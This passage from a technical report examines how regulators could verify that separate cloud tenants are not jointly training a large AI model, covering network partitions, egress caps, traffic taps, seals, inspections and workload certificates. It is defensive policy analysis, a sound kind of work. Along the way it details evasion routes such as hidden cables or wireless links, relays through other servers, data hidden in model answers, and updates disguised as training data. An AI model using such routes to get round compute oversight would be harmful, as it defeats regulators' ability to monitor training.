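Storage also creates a problem for any claim about data rates, because A and B don't have to be connected at the same time. A could save a model in March and B could load it in June. The verifier can account for this when calculating the network's narrowest point by representing each machine once for every hour of the rental. An edge then joins each copy to the next, with a capacity equal to the amount of data the machine can store. A 10 TB disk becomes a 10 TB edge, which has room for fifty 200 GB models. The verifier also has to count any data already on the disk when the rental began.

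Weights can also pass from one tenant to the next on the local drives of rented servers. If the operator doesn't erase the drives between customers, B gets whatever A left there, and no network evidence would reveal the transfer. To rule this out, the verifier would need proof of the erasure or a record of the weights from which B's training started.

### The internet

Tenants that connect over the internet can use a relay that the verifier cannot inspect. Tenant A can send its updates to a server rented from another company, and tenant B can fetch them from there. Signed tables from the cloud's own equipment would show only that both tenants have internet access.

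This path isn't necessarily slow either. According to *What are the bandwidth limits per instance or public IP* from CoreWeave, a GPU rental company, there is no separate limit for each public address. A server's network card determines its maximum speed, although the bandwidth is shared and not guaranteed. CoreWeave recommends InfiniBand for training across several servers, but servers that exchange data only periodically don't need it.

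### Why the front-end network can't be closed

A verifier could have the NVLink and management paths closed without much harm to anyone. The front-end network is the hardest case because tenants need it for legitimate work. Netris notes that people must be able to reach deployed models from the internet and that workloads must download software and use outside services.

Training needs it too. In the worked example, the model and its optimizer state total about 600 GB. Saving them once an hour averages 1.3 Gbit/s, almost 17 times the rate of the periodic exchange. So the verifier has to allow a lot of traffic and still show that it doesn't contain the tenants' updates.

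### Capping the outgoing rate

AI developers already limit outgoing traffic, but they do it to make model weights harder to steal. Weights are large files, so a thief who has broken into the network needs a long time to copy them out over a slow connection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (limits on outgoing traffic) that the company introduced for the systems holding its weights when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calls this control more experimental than its other new ones. It expects to eventually set the limits so low that an attacker would struggle to get the weights out before being noticed, but it doesn't publish a figure.

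*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar limits for developers who want to withstand the most capable state attackers. It doesn't set a number either, so each organisation would choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. For example, making a 1 TB model take 100 days to copy would require a limit of about 0.9 Mbit/s.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin do give a figure. They suggest a limit of 1 to 10 Mbit/s between servers, which would let a developer serve users but not train large models. They tested the idea on two servers with two A100s each:

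- Ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter model sent about 2 GB/s between the servers.
- DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps, sent nothing most of the time and then bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB.
- Serving a language model averaged about 10 kB/s.

Their monitor caught both kinds of training, but the test used two servers with nothing else on the network, which is an easy case. One of their alerts goes off when a server sends 2 GB in an hour. The periodic exchange in the worked example would trigger it by sending 36 GB an hour, but so would a legitimate 600 GB save. The monitor also ran on machines that the monitored party controlled, and they admit that such a party could trivially fake the results.

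The exact bandwidth also matters. At 10 Mbit/s, a 50 GB update takes about 11 hours to send. Waiting for each update would slow two tenants' training by a factor of nine, compared with 80 at 1 Mbit/s, and patient tenants might accept the smaller delay.

Loading a model for ordinary use also exceeded the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider making an exception for occasional bursts, but this would be a mistake here because a DiLoCo update is itself an occasional burst. An allowance large enough for a 200 GB model would also permit four 50 GB updates. Their safer suggestion is to send all weights first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them on.

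### What would a cap cost a tenant with many users?

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs serving a language model at full capacity send out about 40 GB/s, which is 3.2 Mbit/s per GPU. At that rate, a tenant with 10,000 GPUs would need 32 Gbit/s. If a verifier capped that tenant at 80 Mbit/s, the tenant could keep only 25 of its GPUs busy.

That estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every token leaves in its own 200-byte package. At 2 bytes per token, the figure that Sarbakysh and Moskvin use, the same cap would support 2,500 GPUs, so the tenant would still lose three quarters of its capacity. Images need much more bandwidth than text. In the two-server experiment, generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of 700 kB/s, so 14 such streams peaking together would use nearly all of the 80 Mbit/s.

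Raising the cap in proportion to the tenant's size doesn't solve this. Traffic to users grows with the number of GPUs, but the traffic needed for joint training doesn't, so any cap high enough for a large tenant's users leaves room for joint training traffic. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes limiting each group of machines, such as a rack of 72 GPUs, to the bandwidth it needs to serve a model of a fixed maximum size. By the estimate from Cankaya and colleagues, such a rack would need about 230 Mbit/s, nearly three times the rate in the worked example.

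### Recording the traffic

The verifier could instead leave the rates unchanged and record the traffic. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, equipment at the edge of the data center hashes all data entering and leaving. The verifier keeps the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and for each one the operator must produce the matching data and rerun the work to show where the data came from.

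Random checks can detect even a small share of false records. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. An 80 Mbit/s exchange would be 0.25% of the 32 Gbit/s that the 10,000-GPU tenant sends to its users, so 3,200 checks would almost certainly detect it.

The cost also seems bearable. For 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 1,260 PB of data a year, which would fit on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They put this at under 1% of the data center's cost. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the recording equipment would add less than 0.01% for traffic with the outside world and 0.2% to 1.5% for traffic inside the data center.

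If both tenants are in the same building, A can leave a file in the building's storage for B to pick up. The file never crosses the edge, so the equipment there doesn't record the transfer. Cankaya and colleagues say that operators could place the equipment closer to the servers, but it would then also have to record storage traffic, which their estimate of the data volume doesn't include.

Model updates are also hard to recognise. The operator can check a chatbot's answer by generating it again and comparing the results, but an encrypted backup is harder to check. The verifier would need the key, and would still have to distinguish a tenant's own backup from an update meant for someone else.

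A tenant could also hide data inside answers that look normal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that their checks would miss about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity, that is 40 Mbit/s, or half the rate in the example, but for a tenant with 10,000 it is only 2 Mbit/s. They expect this leakage to fall as methods of exactly repeating a model's calculations improve. Tenants might also signal through the hardware they share, such as through heat or power use, but Cankaya and colleagues exclude these channels from their analysis and give no rates for them.

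### Declaring every flow

Under this approach, each tenant would declare in advance where its data needs to go and how fast, and the operator's equipment would block everything else. Clouds already have many of the tools for this. NICo can filter traffic by address and port, and Netris controls traffic between two private networks with lists of permitted addresses.

A tenant that only trains could manage with a short list:

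| Flow | Maximum rate | Could it reach B? |
|---|---|---|
| From a dataset store that A can read but not change | 10 Gbit/s | No, because A sends no files |
| To a store for saved weights that only A can read | 2 Gbit/s | No, if the permissions hold |
| To A's administrators | 1 Mbit/s | Yes |

Only the last flow could carry updates to B, so the outgoing capacity that matters is 1 Mbit/s. That is low enough to hinder even periodic exchange, but A can still save its work every hour. The proof now depends mostly on the storage permissions, so the verifier needs good evidence for them. A will also want to export its finished model, which requires one large exception that the verifier can record.

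The list helps much less when a tenant serves the public, because any of its users could be tenant B or a machine acting for B, and an address doesn't show who reads the data in the end.

The most promising arrangement is probably to divide each tenant's machines. Training machines would have a short list of declared flows, and machines that serve users would be on a separate network where the verifier records the traffic. To protect weights, Thiergart and colleagues similarly recommend keeping systems that need a lot of data inside a protected area and having the developer reduce the results before they leave. A finished model would still have to move from the training machines to the serving machines, but that happens rarely and at a known time, whereas periodic exchange in the worked example needs a transfer every 83 minutes.

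### Adding up the paths

A verifier has to check all the networks together, because a server can relay data from one to another. Suppose that a third customer's server, C1, shares an InfiniBand partition with A, and that C1's front-end network peers with B's. The capacity between A and B is zero on each network alone, because C1 has no InfiniBand connection to B and A has no front-end route to C1. But C1 can receive A's data over InfiniBand and send it to B over the front-end network, at up to 400 Gbit/s if both of its ports are that fast.

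In terms of the network's narrowest point, and as long as the servers themselves can forward data fast enough,

C_all(A, B) ≥ C_InfiniBand(A, B) + C_NVLink(A, B) + C_front-end(A, B) + C_management(A, B)

For C1, every term on the right is zero and the left side is 400 Gbit/s. The verifier therefore has to put all the networks, storage systems and shared servers into one graph and find its smallest cut.

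How much an attested back-end partition restricts joint training depends on the total bandwidth of the connections outside it. The partition removes the network built for exchange at every step, but the front-end ports in NVIDIA's design are fast enough to replace it. Suppose the operator rents out whole racks, keeps tenants off the management network and limits all front-end paths between A and B, including storage and the internet, to 2 Gbit/s in total. Exchanging 16-bit gradients would take 800 seconds for every 10-second training step, making step-by-step joint training impractical. But joint training with periodic exchange would use only one twenty-fifth of that limit and run at full speed.

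## Does the proof hold if the cloud operator is not trusted?

Signed partition tables would add little if the operator were honest, because a regulator could ask it for the settings. They would help most against an operator that colludes with the tenants but doesn't make its own hardware. That operator could no longer connect the tenants with a quick command and would have to use extra cables or machines, which inspectors can find. If the verifier also distrusts the company that made the hardware, the signatures prove very little by themselves.

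### If only the tenants are dishonest

An honest operator's billing records are hard for tenants to falsify. Heim and colleagues found that tenants can fake much of the information that identifies them. Tenants can also disguise their power use and network traffic, though this would probably slow their work. But they would find it very hard or impossible to alter the record of which machines they rented and for how long.

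A regulator can use those rental records to decide which tenants to investigate. Suppose two tenants each declare a run of 6 × 10^24 operations, as in the earlier example, to stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 40% of peak speed, each run takes about 4.2 million hours of H100 time. If 20 of the operator's customers had rented that much, the regulator would have 190 pairs to consider. It could rule out any pair whose rentals didn't overlap in time, unless it was also looking for handovers.

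The operator also knows which servers can communicate and how much data passes between them. Heim and colleagues regard both as clues that servers are sharing a job. Job numbers in packet headers, like those Cisco is developing, could make these records easier to search.

The records are weaker evidence when the tenants use a relay outside the cloud, because the operator sees only that A uploads to one address and B downloads from another. In the worked example, the operator could look for A uploading 50 GB every 83 minutes and B downloading 50 GB soon afterwards. But the tenants could avoid this pattern by sending small pieces continuously, as some low-communication methods already do.

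Attestation is still useful when the company is honest, because a single dishonest administrator with access to UFM could join two tenants without the company's knowledge. A change counter in the switches would show that somebody had changed the tables.

### If the operator helps the tenants

An operator that joins the scheme holds the administrator passwords for the subnet manager, writes the inventory and controls the building. The table below assumes that cards and switches sign their live partition tables and count every change. Signing would mainly remove the advantage the operator gets from the passwords.

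| What the operator does | Would signed tables reveal it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds A1's card to tenant B's partition | Yes | Test packets from A1 to B1 |
| Turns off key checks on the switches | Yes, if the signed report includes that setting | Test packets with the wrong key |
| Puts a third customer's server in both partitions | Yes, if the verifier knows which cards share a server | Opening the server |
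| Plugs an unlisted server into a listed switch | Yes, if the switch reports every live port | Counting machines and cables |
| Adds new network cards to A1 and B1 and joins them with a cable | No | Opening the servers and tracing cables |
| Moves A's GPUs to another server | No | Checking the GPUs' serial numbers |
| Passes the verifier's challenge to a genuine card elsewhere | No | A register of cards and their locations, with seals |
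| Carries a disk of weights from A's server to B's | No | Guards, cameras and searches |

A direct cable is probably the simplest way around signed tables. The network cards added for it aren't in the inventory, so the verifier never challenges them, and the listed cards continue to report the correct partitions. An ordinary 1 Gbit/s office cable is fast enough for periodic exchange. It only has to join one of A's servers to one of B's, since each can pass data on to its tenant's other machines. A small wireless adapter in each server could also be fast enough and would leave no cable to find.

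Staff might report the scheme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. The operator might need only one administrator or technician to connect the tenants. The tenants need engineers to write and run the joint training code, so a whistleblower is more likely to come from their side.

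### Inspections, seals and random checks

To find hidden hardware, inspectors would first open every server, record its parts and seal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends random inspections and security cameras to detect later changes to the connections between chips. It also recommends monitoring the network equipment supply chain, because someone could tamper with an approved slow cable to make it faster.

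A broken seal shows inspectors that someone has opened a server since their last visit, though a seal can't prevent this. Without seals, the operator could remove the extra cards the night before an inspection. The operator will also worry about what the inspectors might see or do. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where representatives of the inspected country accompany inspectors at all times.

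Repairs make sealing harder. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's Llama 3 training run to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a hall with 8,192 GPUs would have about four a day. For each repair that broke a seal, the verifier would need a witness, or at least a camera recording and a new seal.

If checking everything costs too much, the verifier can check a random sample. The chance of finding at least one false record is

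P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the share of records that are false and k is the number of records checked. With p at 0.1% and k at 3,200, this gives the 96% chance that Cankaya and colleagues report. The total number of records hardly matters, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million.

The formula assumes that the verifier picks records at random, the operator can't predict or influence the choice, and a check always detects a false record. If checks missed half of the false records, the chance of detection would fall from 96% to 80%. The formula also assumes that every relevant record is in the pool, but traffic over a hidden cable leaves no record there.

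Finding rare violations takes many more checks. At 32 Gbit/s, the tenant in the earlier example sends its users about 10,400 TB in 30 days. A 200 GB model is 0.002% of that. If all the records are the same size, 3,200 checks have only a 6% chance of finding the transfer, and raising that to 96% would take roughly 170,000 checks.

The same problem affects inspections of servers. If the operator has joined two of 1,024 servers with a hidden cable, inspectors who open 100 servers at random have a 19% chance of opening at least one of the two. They would have to open almost 800 for a 95% chance. Monthly visits would help if the cable stayed in place, since opening 100 random servers a month for a year would give a 92% chance. But for a violation this small, inspecting every server once and then checking every seal is more reliable.

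### If the maker is also a suspect

The maker vouches for the hardware, so a dishonest maker could approve firmware that reports one partition table and enforces another. It could also certify a key held by ordinary software, which could then sign any table the operator wanted.

How much this matters depends on who is inspecting whom. Chinese inspectors have reason to doubt NVIDIA's certificates, but a US inspector at a Chinese cloud may rely on them because the Chinese operator doesn't control them. If both countries' clouds used Huawei hardware, the positions would be reversed.

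Inspectors could try to examine the hardware. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to confirm both that a chip matches its claimed design and that the design contains no backdoor. To compare a chip with its design, specialists strip away its layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys it, so inspectors could only do this to a sample. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers it infeasible to verify the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

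Reference values are an easier problem. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could create them together by running an approved start-up in a protected environment. The two sides would also need a way to revoke stolen or misused keys.

Inspectors could also test the network directly, without relying on certificates. They could plug their own machine into A1's switch port, send packets with each of the 32,766 partition numbers available to tenants, and see which packets reach B1. This would show what the switches were enforcing at the time, but it would miss a backdoor that opened only after a secret signal.

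Using cards and switches made by different companies might also help, because both companies would have to lie for a report about the partition to be false. Operators can mix suppliers on Ethernet, but this is harder on InfiniBand, where NVIDIA supplies most of the equipment.

### Network taps that neither side has to trust

A network tap copies the traffic on a link, so the verifier can check what the network carried without relying on reports from cards and switches. Like Cankaya and colleagues, Harack and colleagues would hash all the traffic. The operator would later reveal the data in a jointly secured data center. Harack and colleagues suggest using this method alongside evidence from the AI chips, so that the two sources of evidence rely on different roots of trust.

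But someone has to build the tap, and neither side will want to trust the other's device. Cankaya and colleagues designed their tap for the edge of a data center to avoid this problem. It works as follows:

1. The operator and the verifier generate random numbers together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and their devices then combine the two. Neither side can choose the result.
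2. A device in the link uses these numbers to overwrite parts of the packet headers that could hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that a sender can't hide a message in their timing.
3. Another device hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. Passive optical splitters, which divert some of the light in a fibre, let each side watch what the other side's devices send. Each can check the other's work but can't interfere with it.

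The design still needs practical testing. A software simulation ran at about 39 Mbit/s, far below the 100 Gbit/s of a typical edge link, but other engineers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 Gbit/s. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much to develop as a small team of engineers for a few months.

The tap also depends on physical inspection, because it is useless if the operator can get data out another way. But guarding the few fibres that leave a building should be easier than searching 1,024 servers.

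### Taps inside the back-end network

Two tenants in the same hall can exchange data without sending it outside the building, so the verifier would also want taps on the back-end network. Cankaya, in a research note last updated in April 2026, considers such taps feasible but harder to build.

On optical links, a splitter can copy the traffic without delaying it. But it weakens the signal, and engineers still have to determine whether some links would need amplifiers. Copper links within racks are harder to tap. A device would have to receive each signal and send it again, which adds at least 60 nanoseconds of delay, and the device's maker would have to add an output for the copy. Alternatively, the switch chip's maker, and no one else, could modify the chip. Cankaya expects developing a tap for copper links to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

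The amount of data is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues calculate that one tap could fill a 1 TB drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples. They say no one yet knows how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared.

Checking that two tenants are separate should be much easier. The verifier only needs to notice packets passing from A's side to B's, without having to understand the traffic. A 50 GB update fills about 12 million InfiniBand packets of 4 KB each. If the taps recorded one packet header in every million at random, the chance of missing the whole update would be about 1 in 200,000. Encrypting the contents wouldn't hide the transfer, because the switches have to read each packet's destination address.

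But the taps have to be in the right places, because a tap above a switch misses data that passes between two servers on that switch. The operator could solve this by giving each tenant whole blocks of servers and switches, so that any data passing directly from tenant A to tenant B would cross a tapped link. The verifier would still have to look for third servers relaying data, and the taps would miss data sent over any cable they weren't attached to.

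This work is moving quickly but still seems to be at the design stage, as none of the sources cited here describes a working tap on a back-end network. Cankaya and colleagues have announced further work on back-end taps. A researcher in the field reports in the post *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants in a recent discussion had mostly agreed on a first version of a wider verification system. It would use devices that operators can add to existing data centers and wouldn't rely on either side's chips. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, lists taps among the tools that some verification schemes need. Amodo builds such tools and is asking companies and governments which claims they most want to verify.

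### Chips with a fixed set of partners

Another approach uses the fixed groups mentioned earlier to limit which chips can work together. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues discussed building this limit into new chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapts the idea to existing chips by using special network equipment.

A fixed set gives strong evidence even if the operator is dishonest, because no partition setting can enlarge it. It also discloses very little, since inspectors don't need to see the tenants' models, data or algorithms. But the verifier has to trust the chip maker if the limit is built into the chip, or inspect the network equipment and cables if the limit is in the network equipment.

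Most of the burden of fixed GPU sets would fall on honest customers. A tenant who rents 10,000 GPUs needs fast links between all of them, and the operator couldn't resize the sets as customers came and went. The links outside each set would also have to be slow enough to hinder periodic data exchange. Fixed sets therefore seem better suited to a treaty that bans all large training runs than to a commercial cloud.

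### Certificates for the training job

Partitions, taps and fixed sets are all evidence about connections. A workload certificate would describe the training itself. Baker and colleagues outline a system that could work like this:

1. The tenant declares what kind of job it is running and where the chips store the model's weights and data.
2. Software that the chips verify at start-up checks whether the declaration is accurate.
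3. The chips sign a certificate that links the code and data to the trained model.
4. The verifier adds up the computing time on all the certificates and compares it with the total that the tenant used.

The last step is meant to expose missing certificates. A tenant with 10,000 GPUs for 30 days has 7.2 million GPU-hours. If its certificates cover only 6 million, it has to explain the other 1.2 million.

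Such certificates could provide evidence that partition tables can't. If they identified a run's starting weights, they could reveal a handover. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a certificate could list the cluster's chips. Finding B's chips on A's certificate would then be strong evidence of joint training. But A might disguise B's updates as ordinary training data, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that disguised weights and data are difficult to recognise.

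The chips would also have to be very secure. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies. If existing AI chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari assessed 20 governance mechanisms and placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature, but rated operators' billing records usable now.

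### How the evidence compares

| Evidence | What it shows | Main cost | What it discloses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's records | Who rented which machines, and when | Little, since operators already keep them | Customers' identities and usage | The operator lies |
| Signed partition tables | Which machines could exchange packets on one network | New firmware and a register of cards | The network's layout | The maker lies, or there is a hidden link |
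| Taps at the edge | What entered and left the building | Under 0.01% of the data center's cost for equipment, plus storage | Hashes, and sampled data in a secure facility | Data can leave another way |
| Taps on the back-end network | What crossed the tapped links | About 0.2% to 1.5% of the data center's cost | Hashes and packet headers | Data crosses an untapped link |
| Fixed sets of chips | Which chips can exchange data quickly | Less flexibility for large tenants | Almost nothing about the work | Someone changes the links, or the maker lies |
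| Job certificates | What a training run used and produced | Years of research and possibly new chips | Code, data and weights, at least to the checking software | Someone defeats the chip's security, or the maker lies |

### Why operators and makers may object

An operator may not want a regulator, let alone a foreign government, to know how its network is built or how much each customer rents. One answer is to give the tables to an auditor who reports only the capacity between A and B. Heim and colleagues note that operators already share some customer records with other companies to prevent fraud, and with governments when the law requires it, but recommend that operators tell customers clearly what they collect and how they use it.

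Taps are a more serious concern because they could be spying devices themselves. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides agree on a simple, open design, scan the finished devices, take some of them apart and physically limit how much data the taps can send.

Operators could also worry about liability. An operator that wrongly certified two tenants as separate might have to answer to the regulator, and if it wrongly reported a connection, an innocent customer might sue. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate in identifying types of AI work may be too high, given the consequences of a false report. At that rate, an operator that checked 200 innocent customers could wrongly report 10. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by asking operators to certify only what their equipment recorded and leaving the conclusion to the regulator.

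Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for US operators to sell their services abroad, especially to foreign governments. They argue that many countries would need to adopt similar rules, because AI developers could otherwise move to places with weaker ones.

For hardware makers, the most sensitive issue is remote control. CNAS (2024), a US think tank, proposed "operating licenses" for AI chips. A security module in the chip would need a license key that the maker or a regulator renewed periodically. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the regulator cited claims that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. NVIDIA strongly denied that the chips had backdoors. CSIS warns that the more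 buyers associate US chips with built-in enforcement, the more room foreign competitors will have to offer alternatives.

A signed partition table is much less intrusive than an operating licence because it only reports a setting. But a buyer can't easily confirm that the firmware does nothing else. For systems that include enforcement, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any action, or letting the verifier see licences without being able to withhold them. Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate verification devices than in new features for AI chips. These devices don't need the most advanced chips, so rival states could make them together in an older factory, perhaps after only several months of focused work.
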